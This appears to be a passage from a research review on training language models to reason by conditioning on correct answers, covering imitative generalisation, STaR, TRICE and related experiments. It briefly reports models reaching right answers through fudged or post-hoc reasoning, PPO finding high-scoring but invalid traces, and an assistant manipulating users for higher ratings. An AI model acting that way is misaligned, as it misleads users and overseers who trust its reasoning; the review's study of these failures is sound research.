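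One of their own informal tests, which asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper articles were authentic, suggests caution. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, as a sensible reasoner might if it knew its training data ended around then. But it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July, and a report of success in midterm elections in a year without midterms. Newer models would probably do better on the dates, but a model can evidently respond to one clue about where a text came from and miss others that are just as obvious.

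How much this matters depends on how developers impose the condition. If they write in the prompt that the following proof is correct, the output shifts towards a machine author only if the network makes that inference, and a network that works by heuristics may not. If they use rejection sampling, the check filters whatever mix of styles the network has learned, and Bayes' rule describes the mix that remains, however the network works inside.

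The success rates in the formula are then those of the model's own attempts, not those of real authors. A weak model that had learned the style of AI-written proofs but couldn't prove anything would fail as often in that style as in a human one, so filtering would leave the AI share at 1%. The share should grow once the model can solve hard problems in an AI style that it can't solve in a human one.

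### Labelling the author, date and type of a text

If the problem is that the model has to guess who is writing, developers could tell it. In *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, Abram Demski (2026) proposes labeling training text with available metadata, such as its author, date, topic and type. A user who wanted a news article from 2030 would then set the type to "news article" and the date to 2030. If she asked an ordinary chatbot for the same article, she couldn't tell whether the result was a real extrapolation, an imitation of science fiction, or something written to please her.

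Hubinger and colleagues earlier suggested marking each text with its date and web address, at random points, so that developers could also have the model predict where a text came from. Demski goes further, proposing to train the model on many kinds of query, each kept separate from the text it is about. For some queries the model would predict a label given the text, and for others a text given its labels.

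Demski also wants the answers to be consistent with each other, and gives an example of inconsistency. His brother uploaded some of his emails to Anthropic's chatbot Claude so that it could learn his style. Claude summarised the style as clear, concise and professional. The new emails it wrote from that summary sounded like Spock from *Star Trek*, because the summary had left out what made his writing distinctive.

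To prevent this, Demski would train the two directions to agree. The model's estimate of the author, given a text, should match the estimate that Bayes' rule gives from how likely each author is to write that text. Training would penalise the KL divergence between the two estimates. This partly answers the objection about literal Bayesian reasoning, because developers would train the network until its answers were roughly consistent instead of just hoping they were.

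Labels would help most when a prompt is ambiguous. A prompt that looks like the top of an academic paper could come from a real paper, a parody or an example in a collection of prompts. With a label for human authorship, developers could condition directly on a human author. But the label would have to be extremely reliable. On the hard question above, a right answer is 5,000 times as likely from an AI author as from a human one. To keep the chance that a right answer came from an AI below 5%, no more than about one in 95,000 of the texts labelled as human could be machine-written.

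Some problems would remain even with perfect labels. No training text comes from 2030, so the model has to extrapolate, and Demski concedes that it might still draw on science fiction. Also, if most texts labeled with an author are academic papers, the model may write in an academic style whenever a user names an author. Demski suggests having the training process estimate the missing labels along with the network's parameters. His proposal is a plan for experiments that others might run, and it leaves aside several risks from advanced AI.

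When people get a question wrong, the labels also don't mark which answer is true. A correctly labelled text by a careful mathematician still contains her mistakes. In the card puzzle, 60% of the answers would still be wrong, though the model could at least be asked for the work of logicians.

### Imitative generalisation

Imitative generalisation is a different response to Christiano's worry. It still uses human answers, but first tries to give the humans what the model has learned. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* with an example about dog breeds.

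The developers have a set of dog photos, D, labeled by breed, and an unlabeled set, D′, that they want to label. The people they employ know what dogs are but can't name the breeds. In D, every husky is standing on snow, while in D′ some of the huskies are on grass. A network trained on D might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. It might equally learn that a photo shows a husky if the bottom half is mostly white. Both rules fit D perfectly, and nothing about neural networks makes training favor the first.

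A person would prefer the sensible one at once. The scheme therefore searches for a written guide, g, that people find plausible and that also helps them explain the labels in D:

g* = argmax_g [ log H(g) + Σ_{(x, y) in D} log H(y | x, g) ]

H(g) is the probability that a person assigns to guide g before looking at the data. H(y | x, g) is the probability that she assigns to breed y for photo x if she assumes g is true. Argmax_g is the guide that maximizes the expression in brackets.

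The two rules about huskies get the same score from the sum over D. If people find the wolf-like description 1,000 times as plausible as the rule about white pixels, its total score is higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9. The developers then give the higher-scoring guide to people, who use it to label the photos in D′ and label the huskies on grass correctly.

By Bayes' rule, the expression in brackets is the logarithm of the guide's posterior probability, apart from a constant. The search therefore does the updating that a person would do if she had time to study every photo in D. This can lead to conclusions she would have resisted. Suppose people find an odd rule a million times less plausible than a familiar one, but the odd rule gives each correct label a probability of 90% and the familiar one gives it 60%. Each photo then adds log 1.5, about 0.41, to the log odds in favor of the odd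 rule, so 35 photos are enough to outweigh its initial disadvantage of log 1,000,000, about 13.8.

Nobody could ask people to judge every guide in a long search, so networks learn to imitate their judgements. The training goes as follows.

1. People judge how plausible various guides are, usually by comparing two at a time, and a network learns to predict their judgements.
2. People judge how well a breed fits a photo if a given guide is true, and a second network learns to predict those judgements.
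3. A search looks for the guide with the highest total score. As it reaches new kinds of guide, the developers collect new judgements and retrain both networks.
4. People judge photos from D′ with the best guide in hand, and a final network learns to predict what they say.

People judge only two things here, how plausible a guide is and how well an answer fits, given the guide. Developers can collect both kinds of judgement on the same kind of material that the network will be used on. People make the step from snowy huskies to huskies on grass, which a network might get wrong. If the networks imitate people well enough, the final answers are close to what a person would say if she had learned from all the data.

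The mimic in the data-centre example reports what an uninformed person would believe. With imitative generalisation, the person would ideally have a guide containing what the model has learned about such break-ins, including how intruders alter logs, so she would be less likely to trust the logs. The scheme doesn't condition on the answer being right, so it doesn't favour an AI author the way filtering does.

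Imitative generalisation might also cover a kind of knowledge that debate handles badly. On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Barnes pointed out that a model may rely on a rule of thumb simply because it worked throughout the training data. If a debater cites such a rule, the judge can't check it without going through the data, which she can't do every time a rule comes up. Imitative generalisation scores the rule against the data once, during the search.

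### Guides that are too large or too persuasive

Barnes admits that labelling dogs doesn't really need the scheme, because the developers could buy a book about breeds. The scheme is meant for subjects on which no such book exists and people couldn't write one by looking at examples. The guide to such a subject may be far too long to read. For example, everything a vision model has learned about images would fill an enormous text, and most of it would be irrelevant to any given photo. Barnes hopes that amplification or debate could help people find and use the relevant parts.

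Finding the guide is also difficult, because it is a long piece of text and the search has no gradient to follow. Developers might train a model to imitate how people explore possible guides.

Barnes thinks the biggest problem is that some knowledge may be hard to put into words efficiently. A blind person could in principle label photos from written instructions, but the instructions would have to explain how to find edges and shapes pixel by pixel. Barnes suggests that people may be in a similar position with a subject like protein folding. The instructions could instead be a neural network with notes on its parts, for example that a certain unit responds to dogs' ears. The blind person could then run the network and use the notes to tell that the dog has pointed ears and a fluffy coat.

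The notes might be false, though. If part of the network detects snow, a note calling it a husky detector fits D as well as a true note does. The plausibility score is supposed to prevent this, because a person who sees that this part responds without any signal from ears, coat or tail should find the note hard to believe. It is unclear whether people could follow a large network well enough to make such judgements, and Barnes doesn't claim that a good enough set of notes always exists.

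Some readers doubted the human judgements because people are bad at judging how likely even fairly simple claims are, and a guide might contain thousands of claims that depend on one another. One answer is that there is no better standard available than the considered opinion of a person with good help. She can adopt the network's assumptions if she thinks they are better than hers. She also only has to say whether a given change makes the guide more or less plausible, without assigning a probability to the whole guide.

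That answer assumes that she can't easily be fooled, but the search looks for the guide that scores highest, which may be a true one or a false one that people overrate. Suppose only one guide in a million is false but persuasive enough that people believe it. A search through a billion guides would find about 1,000 of these, and they would score among the highest.

Barnes agreed with Filan that this kind of problem is real for debate, where a capable model might find arguments that people wrongly find convincing. She thought the most obvious versions were fairly easy to fix, for example by banning certain kinds of rhetoric, having monitors look out for suspicious arguments, or stopping short of the most persuasive argument available, but she was not confident these measures would be enough. They could also be applied to guides, though stopping the search early would also rule out some true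 guides that people find hard to accept.

According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano thinks neural networks start from the "wrong universal prior", which doesn't capture what people believe. Imitative generalisation would replace it with a person's prior. The same notes say it is an understatement that some details of his original idea still needed work, and Barnes describes the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

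## Experiments: training on reasoning that reached the right answer

To condition a real model on correct answers, developers have to collect reasoning traces that reached the right answer and train on them. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this since 2022. Nearly all their experiments measure how often the final answer is right or how much probability the model gives to a reference text. Very few compare a trace with anything a person thought or wrote, so there is much more evidence about accuracy than about whether the reasoning still resembles a person's.

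### STaR: keep the successes and explain the failures

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described a training loop for a model that can already reason a little. The loop requires a set of questions with known answers and a few worked examples. Each round has five steps.

1. The model reads the worked examples and a question, then writes a trace and an answer.
2. If the answer is right, the developers keep the trace.
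3. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer as a hint, and the developers keep the new trace if it ends in that answer.
4. The developers delete the hints, as though the model had written every trace unaided.
5. They fine-tune the original model on the traces they kept, which means training it further on this smaller collection. The fine-tuned model writes the traces for the next round.

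One hinted example asks where you put your grapes just before checking out and marks "grocery cart" as correct, so the only task left is to explain why that answer makes sense. Without hints, the training loop eventually stops making progress on the questions that the model always gets wrong.

STaR discards every trace that reaches a wrong answer, so the model can't learn from those traces what to avoid. It also misses most of the variety among traces that reach the right answer, because it uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and so produces one trace per question. In the earlier example with three methods, greedy decoding would always choose the shortcut, so every trace that survived step 2 would use it, even though about half the traces in the posterior are sound.

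The hinted traces move the training data further from the posterior. A model given the answer may write traces that it would rarely write without it, and STaR doesn't correct for the difference.

Zelikman and colleagues gave up variety because, when they sampled more freely, the model reached more right answers through wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, its written working also became nonsensical.

"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" tested its method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The test datasets included CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions with five options, and GSM8K, which has primary-school math word problems.

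| Training | CommonsenseQA (% right) | GSM8K (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| None, only worked examples | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers without traces | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched a GPT-3 model about 30 times larger, fine-tuned on answers alone, which scored 73.0%. On sums with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without written working. Hints helped most in arithmetic, where they let the model learn sums of several lengths at once. They made almost no difference on GSM8K.

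Checking the final answer is a weak filter on CommonsenseQA, since a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Some traces in the experiment contained only remarks related to the topic and no reason for the answer. Zelikman and colleagues also warn that the training loop amplifies any bias that helps a model answer correctly on a particular dataset.

Zelikman and colleagues compared STaR's traces with human ones, which is unusual in this literature. Twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations of CommonsenseQA answers by how well they justified the answer, and were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanation to one a person had written. The researchers think this shows how hard it is to get people to write good explanations for a dataset, not that STaR reasons at a human level. The ranking also didn't measure which explanation sounded human.

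On GSM8K, the model used the same number of calculations as the human solution on 53 to 57% of the problems. When the numbers differed, the model usually used fewer. Sometimes it had skipped steps, but it also solved one seven-step problem in a single step by ignoring irrelevant details. The correctness check did not penalize traces for drifting from the original human style, but keeping the worked examples in the prompt during later rounds reduced this drift.

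Reinforcement learning, which also learns from wrong attempts, has since replaced this loop as the usual way to train reasoning.

### TRICE: one remembered trace per question

TRICE, which Phan and colleagues published in 2023, follows the posterior more closely. It stores one trace for each question and keeps updating it.

1. Before training, a model that can see the answer writes the first stored trace for each question.
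2. During training, the current model writes a new trace for each question in a small batch, without seeing the answer.
3. If the new trace reaches the right answer, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored trace stays.
4. Training makes the stored trace more likely, as long as it is correct.

Step 3 is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a general way to sample from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. The algorithm proposes a new trace z̃ and accepts it in place of the stored trace z with probability

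min(1, P(y* | x, z̃) / P(y* | x, z)).

If each trace determines its answer and the stored trace is correct, this is 1 for a correct proposal and 0 for a wrong one. If the model stopped changing, the distribution of stored traces would converge to the posterior. While the model is still learning, the traces lag behind, especially on hard questions. If the model gets a question right once in 20 attempts, the stored trace for that question lasts 20 visits on average, so early in training the model may be imitating a trace generated by a model that had been given the answer.

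Phan and colleagues also wanted to learn from wrong traces. Let z′ be the stored trace after step 3. The full version of TRICE changes the model in the direction

∇ log P(z′ | x) − β ∇ log P(z̃ | x),

where β is roughly the share of the other questions in the batch that the model has just got right. The second term is a control variate, a quantity that averages zero and that one subtracts to reduce noise. It averages zero because the model's probabilities always add up to 1, so making some traces more likely makes others less likely.

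Suppose β is 0.9. If the new trace is right, z′ and z̃ are the same trace, and the update shrinks to a tenth of its size. If the new trace is wrong, the update makes the stored trace more likely, with a weight of 1, and the wrong trace less likely, with a weight of 0.9. A model that is nearly always right therefore learns mostly from its rare mistakes. DeepSeek-R1's GRPO algorithm has a similar effect because it subtracts the group's average reward.

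Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a sequence of numbers placed in front of each question. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult reasoning tasks.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without traces | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| Imitating human-written traces | not tested | 58.6 |
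| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling, four attempts | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |

STaR seems to have memorised its traces. In each round it trains many times on one fixed set, and by the end of the round it could reproduce that set almost word for word. Greedy decoding then produced the same traces again in the next round. STaR also failed on many hard questions, finding a correct trace for only 80% of the GSM8K training problems, compared with 99% for TRICE. BIG-Bench Hard has only 150 training questions for most tasks, which makes memorising easier and may explain why STaR did worse there than training without traces.

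Phan and colleagues write in their discussion that TRICE beat rejection sampling on both benchmarks, but in their results rejection sampling scored higher on GSM8K. Its lead grew when each method took a majority vote over 40 answers, with 87.0% against 82.3% for TRICE. TRICE learned faster during training, so its advantage on GSM8K may be mainly speed.

The comparison with human-written traces is more relevant to imitation. The model scored 16 percentage points higher when trained on its own successful traces than when trained on human solutions. Phan and colleagues suggest that an imitation loss mostly trains the model to match style, because specifying how somebody phrases an argument takes far more bits than specifying the argument. They say they didn't formally evaluate the quality of the reasoning, so the result doesn't show whether TRICE's traces were sounder than the human ones or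 only more useful for training the model.

### Sampling from the posterior directly

Hu and colleagues, whose random-number experiment was described earlier, trained a model to sample traces directly from the posterior. They used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. The reward R(z) is the probability that the original model would write trace z and follow it with the correct answer. This probability is P(z | x) P(y* | x, z), so sampling traces in proportion to it gives the posterior.

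Suppose one trace has a reward of 0.03 and another 0.01. A model that maximises its average reward ends up writing only the first, while a GFlowNet writes the first three times as often as the second.

The total reward of all possible traces is impossible to calculate, so training compares traces with their own longer versions. A trace might stop after i tokens or continue and stop after j. In a correct sampler, the probabilities of these two endings have the same ratio as their rewards. The loss is the squared logarithm of the factor by which the two ratios differ, summed over all pairs of stopping points. It reaches zero for every trace only when the sampler matches the posterior. The training traces don't have to come from the current model, so Hu and colleagues also used stored earlier traces, including 50 demonstrations in their arithmetic experiment.

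That experiment used GPT-J with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. Besides the demonstrations, the model had 1,000 sums of three or four numbers with answers but no traces. On new sums of four numbers, the GFlowNet got 75.4% right, compared with 19.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 13.7% for the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. On sums of five numbers, longer than any in training, the figures were 40.7%, 12.8% and 5.6%.

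PPO did badly partly because the original model's probabilities were a poor guide to good reasoning. PPO found traces that scored highly but didn't contain valid calculator requests. This comparison shows the danger of maximising a faulty score, but it is weaker evidence about current reinforcement learning, where the reward usually comes from checking the answer.

Variety also helped in a test on film reviews, which the model had to classify as subjective or objective. It wrote ten traces for each review and took a majority vote on the answer. With ten labelled examples, its accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 64.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 50 examples it no longer had an advantage, scoring 87.7% against 89.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

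In one experiment, Hu and colleagues compared the hidden text with what a person had written. They gave a model the first three sentences and the last sentence of a five-sentence story and asked for the fourth. On a standard measure of similarity to the human sentence, the GFlowNet scored 0.184, ordinary fine-tuning 0.094 and prompting 0.081. Sampling from the posterior therefore brought the text closer to the human original. However, the experiment tested story sentences that had to fit a human-written ending, not steps in an argument.

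All these models had at most 6 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues note that finding good traces for harder problems remains difficult. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* later applied the same family of methods to models that reason about images and reported improvements on four benchmarks.

### A second model that sees the answer

If a model rarely solves a question, a second model that can see the answer might propose useful reasoning traces much faster. Phan and colleagues trained such a proposer alongside the main model, but its traces sometimes shrank until they were empty. With more careful settings, the proposer copied the main model's usual reasoning, including its errors, and then gave the correct answer. In one run, its KL divergence from the main model was 0.61 nats over the reasoning and 42.5 nats over the final answer.

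*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* gives the proposer a different training objective. Write q(z | x, y*) for the proposer's distribution of traces. For any q,

log P(y* | x) ≥ E_q[log P(y* | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y*) ‖ P(z | x)).

The first term on the right rewards traces that lead to the correct answer, and the second penalises traces that the main model wouldn't write unaided. The gap between the two sides equals KL(q ‖ posterior), so the bound is tight when the proposer matches the posterior.

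In the example with three methods, log P(y* | x) is ln 0.535, or −0.63. The bound is ln 0.9 − ln(1/0.3), or −1.31, for a proposer that offers only the sound method, and −0.63 for one that offers the posterior mix, which is 45% shortcut. Maximising the bound therefore favours keeping the shortcut, for the same reason that a KL penalty does.

Training the proposer to raise this bound directly can still make it leak the answer into the trace. The paper therefore reverses the KL divergence when training it, which changes where the training examples come from.

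1. The main model writes traces without seeing the answer, and the proposer learns to imitate the successful ones with the answer in view.
2. The proposer writes several traces for each question.
3. Each trace gets a weight of P(z | x) / q(z | x, y*) × P(y* | x, z), and the main model trains on the traces in proportion to their weights.

The ratio in step 3 makes the correction that STaR lacks. If the proposer is four times as likely as the main model to write a trace, the trace counts for a quarter as much. The ratio is erratic for traces of thousands of tokens, so the researchers use its geometric mean per token. This nearly removes the correction. A 1,000-token trace that the main model is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely to write than the proposer loses only 1% of its weight. The weight then depends mostly on the success rate, and closeness to the main model matters mainly when success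 rates are nearly equal.

The experiments ran the procedure once, on 16,710 mathematics and coding problems that came with traces from DeepSeek-R1 or another reasoning model. The proposer wrote eight responses to each problem, and the final model trained on the best of them together with the original trace. A baseline model trained on the original traces alone. With Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 21.4% before training, 51.4% for the baseline and 55.7% for the new method. On five coding, science and general-knowledge benchmarks, the baseline averaged 40.4% and the new method 46.1%. With an older 32-billion-parameter model, the gain in mathematics was smaller, from 70.3% to 72.0%.

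The new method trained on twice as many traces as the baseline, but this probably doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers hid the answer from the proposer, the mathematics score fell to 48.2%, below the baseline. A proposer that sees the answer evidently finds more useful traces. These experiments don't test whether the traces resemble human reasoning, since the original traces came from machines and the main model had already learned to write like them.

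The paper also finds that GRPO favours easy questions. Compared with maximising log P(y* | x), it gives each question a weight of √(P/(1 − P)), where P is the model's success rate on that question. The weight is 3 for a question the model gets right 90% of the time and 1/3 for one it gets right 10% of the time. Fine-tuning on rejection samples also favours easy questions, with a weight of P.

### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

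All the methods so far need a way to check whether an answer is right. For a long proof or a letter of advice, developers may have a good example written by a person but no automatic check. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward that needs only the example. Given a question x, the model writes a reasoning trace z, and its reward is log P(a* | x, z), the log-probability it then gives to the reference answer a*. The model doesn't have to write its own answer during training.

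Each update makes traces with an above-average reward more likely, as reinforcement learning does. It also makes the reference answer more likely after the trace, which is ordinary imitation.

Rewarding the log-probability of the reference answer, instead of its probability, more strongly discourages traces that leave the model confidently wrong. Suppose two traces are equally likely, and the model gives the reference answer a probability of 90% after one and 0.1% after the other. Raising the 0.1% to 10% adds only five percentage points to the expected success rate, but 2.3 to the average log-probability.

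Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 3 billion parameters. For problems with short answers, they used two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and DeepScaleR, and compared the log reward with a right-or-wrong reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model picks the most likely token at each step of its answer, and when it samples the answer from its own probabilities.

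| Model and problems | Most likely: right-or-wrong | Most likely: log reward | Sampled: right-or-wrong | Sampled: log reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 | 43.3 | 41.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 32.4 | 28.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 37.9 | 38.6 | 25.8 |

When the model answered with its most likely tokens, the log reward did clearly better than the right-or-wrong reward in one case and about equally well in the other three. When answers were sampled, it did worse in all four, because a model trained with the log reward keeps some probability on every plausible answer. Its large advantage was in perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the reference answer more probability and equals 1 when every token gets probability 1. For Qwen on MATH, perplexity was 1.55 with the log reward, 8.25 with the right-or-wrong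 reward and 1.99 after fine-tuning without traces.

The long answers came from a set of proofs and from Alpaca, a set of varied instructions. On these, training with the log reward only matched ordinary fine-tuning without traces. For Qwen on the proofs, both methods lowered perplexity from 3.27 to 2.77.

Using the probability as the reward, without the logarithm, didn't improve the proofs. On a proof of 200 tokens, a perplexity of 3.27 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰³, and 2.77 to about 10⁻⁸⁸. Both are practically zero, so the model gets no useful signal for moving from one to the other, whereas the logarithm rises by 33. Averaging the probabilities of the individual tokens avoids most of this problem and came close to the log reward on long answers.

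The log reward worked on the proofs, but the reasoning traces disappeared. Qwen's shrank from an average of 226 tokens to about five, which is just the formatting, and Llama's shrank from 474 to nine. Training had reverted to fine-tuning without reasoning. At the start of training, the reference answer tended to be more probable after shorter traces, which probably pushed the models to write less. On the short-answer problems, trace length also fell at first but then recovered.

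Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by penalising short traces and adding a stronger KL penalty. Both kept the traces but made the results worse. Before reinforcement learning, getting the model used to answering after a trace also preserved the traces' length, but the final result only matched fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that a long answer gives the network enough room to work things out internally as it writes. Another is that long traces take longer to learn, since it is hard to tell which of several hundred tokens helped. An earlier group beat fine-tuning on long answers with a related reward, after about ten times as much training.

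### Inferring the thoughts behind human text

The people who wrote most of a language model's training text didn't write down the thinking behind it. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) tried to fill in that thinking in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*. In the notation used so far, the written passage takes the place of the correct answer, and the missing thinking takes the place of the trace.

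They split mathematical web pages into passages of about eight sentences. For each passage, they showed OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the preceding text and the passage itself, and asked it for the background knowledge and reasoning that led from one to the other. They then trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the pages with these thoughts added. They put the thought before the passage half the time, to teach the model to think before writing, and after it the other half, to teach the model to infer a thought from finished text.

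The experiment used 480 million tokens of web text. TinyLlama scored 5.7% on MATH after training repeatedly on the plain text, 11.2% after training on 8 billion tokens of fresh text, and 25.4% after training on the text with added thoughts. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the thoughts, is a much stronger model, so some of the gain could have come from its knowledge. To test this, Ruan and colleagues had it rewrite the pages to include detailed reasoning, and TinyLlama scored 19.4% after training on those. Keeping the thoughts separate from the text they explain therefore seems to have helped, beyond any gain from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge.

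They also let TinyLlama improve its own thoughts, after a start on a smaller set from GPT-4o-mini. For each passage X, the model writes four candidate thoughts and picks one at random with probability proportional to

P(Z, X) / q(Z | X).

The numerator is the probability of the model generating thought Z and then passage X. The denominator is the probability of the model inferring Z after seeing X. Suppose two thoughts are equally likely beforehand and equally likely to be inferred from X, but one makes X three times as likely as the other does. The model then picks that thought three times as often. With more candidates, the distribution of chosen thoughts gets closer to the true posterior. The model trains on the chosen thoughts and repeats the process. Its predictions of unseen web pages and its MATH scores improved for at least three rounds, without any reward for correctness.

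This method conditions on what people wrote, including their mistakes. If an essay concludes that Mary has an ace, the method scores highest the thought that makes that conclusion most likely, whether or not it is correct. The method may recover human reasoning, but it does not favor correct reasoning.

It is also unclear how closely the generated thoughts resemble human ones. When GPT-4o-mini added thoughts to a web page that explained a statistical method in broken English, they read like a textbook. Ruan and colleagues describe its output as a stand-in for real human thoughts and measure its value by test scores and likelihood. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) asked for thoughts closer to those of an expert at work, who recalls facts, makes decisions and checks steps. It added such thoughts to scientific and legal texts and compared training on the expanded texts with training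 on the originals. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) generates hidden thoughts with nearly the same instructions as Ruan and colleagues.

*Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether an inferred thought explains a particular person. In its example, somebody in a café orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order, but it would be a better reason to order water. "I like orange juice" explains the choice and helps to predict the next one.

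1. A model sees a conversation and what the person said next, and writes four possible explanations without revealing the person's words.
2. A model that sees only the conversation and one of the explanations predicts what the person will say.
3. A third model judges how close each prediction is to the real remark in style, intent and values.
4. The explanation with the closest prediction wins.

They applied this to two US Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users. The chosen explanations served as examples for a model that predicted the same person's remarks in new conversations. Its predictions beat those based on a single unselected explanation in 54.7% of comparisons, leaving out ties. The figure was 52.1% with a judge from a different company, and 60.7% with two human raters, who compared 100 pairs without knowing which method had produced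 each prediction. The improvement is small but probably real. Using the same score as a reward to train the model that writes the explanations raised the win rate to as much as 70%.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a model to write a thought and then a remark, rewarding it only when the remark was close to the real one. Its explanations won 38.4% of comparisons with the unselected ones. Rewarding only the result produced thoughts that helped that model but were of little use to another model.

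Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that even the selected explanations may not be what the person was thinking. If a customer always orders orange juice because she dislikes the café's water, "I like orange juice" would predict her order just as well.

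## Experiments: whether a right answer means sound reasoning

A cyclist rides 12 km to a village at 12 km/h and rides back at 6 km/h. What is her average speed? One way to work it out is:

1. The ride out takes 1 hour and the ride back takes 2 hours.
2. She covers 24 km in 3 hours.
3. Her average speed is 24 ÷ 3 = 8 km/h.

Somebody who already knows that the answer is 8 might justify it like this:

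1. The average of 12 and 6 is 9.
2. She spends more time at the lower speed, so her average must be a little below 9.
3. Her average speed is 8 km/h.

Every statement in the justification is true, but its last step doesn't follow from the others, which would fit 8.5 just as well. The justification goes wrong at step 3, where the writer took the number from the known answer. If she rides back at 4 km/h instead, the first method gives 24 km in 4 hours, or 6 km/h. The second gives "a little below 8", and a model that had learned to subtract 1 would wrongly answer 7.

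Models write cruder post-hoc rationalisations (justifications of an answer that was already fixed) when that answer is wrong. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes a model that had to reconstruct the reasoning behind students' wrong answers. In one case it correctly derived 18 and then changed the calculation to get 36. In another it correctly found 10 and then subtracted 6 for no reason. The paper calls this "correct-then-fudge".

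### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

A check on the final answer would accept both solutions to the cyclist problem, while a check on each step would reject the second. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback from these two kinds of check in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using the word problems in GSM8K and a model with 70 billion parameters.

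They gave feedback on answers by running STaR's loop without hints, starting from five worked examples and sampling 96 solutions to each problem. They gave feedback on steps by training the model to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. They also trained two reward models to score solutions. One learned to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, and the other learned from human labels to predict whether the steps so far were correct.

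In the test, each trained model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one. Human raters then looked for major mistakes in 200 solutions from each system, all with right answers.

| Model trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong answers (%) | Right answers with a faulty step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
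| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Its own right answers | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Its own solutions that the answer-trained reward model scored highest | Answer-trained reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |

With a majority vote, the model trained on its own right answers did almost as well on final answers as the one that imitated people. It also needed much less human work, since an answer takes one to four tokens and a full solution takes hundreds. But about a fifth of its solutions that reached the right answer contained a faulty step. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the model had to find how many he uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and got the right answer, 12.

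The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The first two rows would have 7.9% and 4.8% faulty solutions if we counted only the mistakes that both raters found, and 31.7% and 18.0% if we counted any mistake that either rater found. The ranking is the same either way, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The reward model trained on answer labels reduced faulty steps, although it had no labels showing which steps were faulty. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer and compare. Swamy and colleagues similarly explained the benefits of reward models by arguing that judging is simpler than writing. A correctness check can therefore encourage sound steps indirectly, if developers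 use it to train a reward model and then train the main model on the reward model's scores.

Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a faulty step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other areas, bad methods can be effective, and filtering by results would reinforce them. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

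### Faults in newer models' right answers

Later studies have found faulty steps in right answers from much stronger models, but their figures vary widely because they count different things.

| Study | Material | Result for right answers |
|---|---|---|
| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three tasks | 50 to 69% fell below an automatic score for sound reasoning |
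| *Reasoning Jury* | Nemotron 3 Super on a 2026 mathematics competition | 0.99 defects per trace, of which 0.17 were fatal |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three frontier models on hard physics questions | 16% contained a false step |

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports the highest rates of flawed reasoning behind right answers. On GSM8K, its automatic score marked the reasoning as flawed for 44 to 63% of right answers, several times the share that human raters found in DeepMind's models. The models differ, but a stricter standard probably accounts for some of the gap. The paper suggests that one model did worst because its longer traces gave it more chances to make a mistake.

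In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models looked for defects in reasoning traces. Traces with wrong answers averaged 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal, so a right answer is good evidence against a fatal defect but doesn't rule one out.

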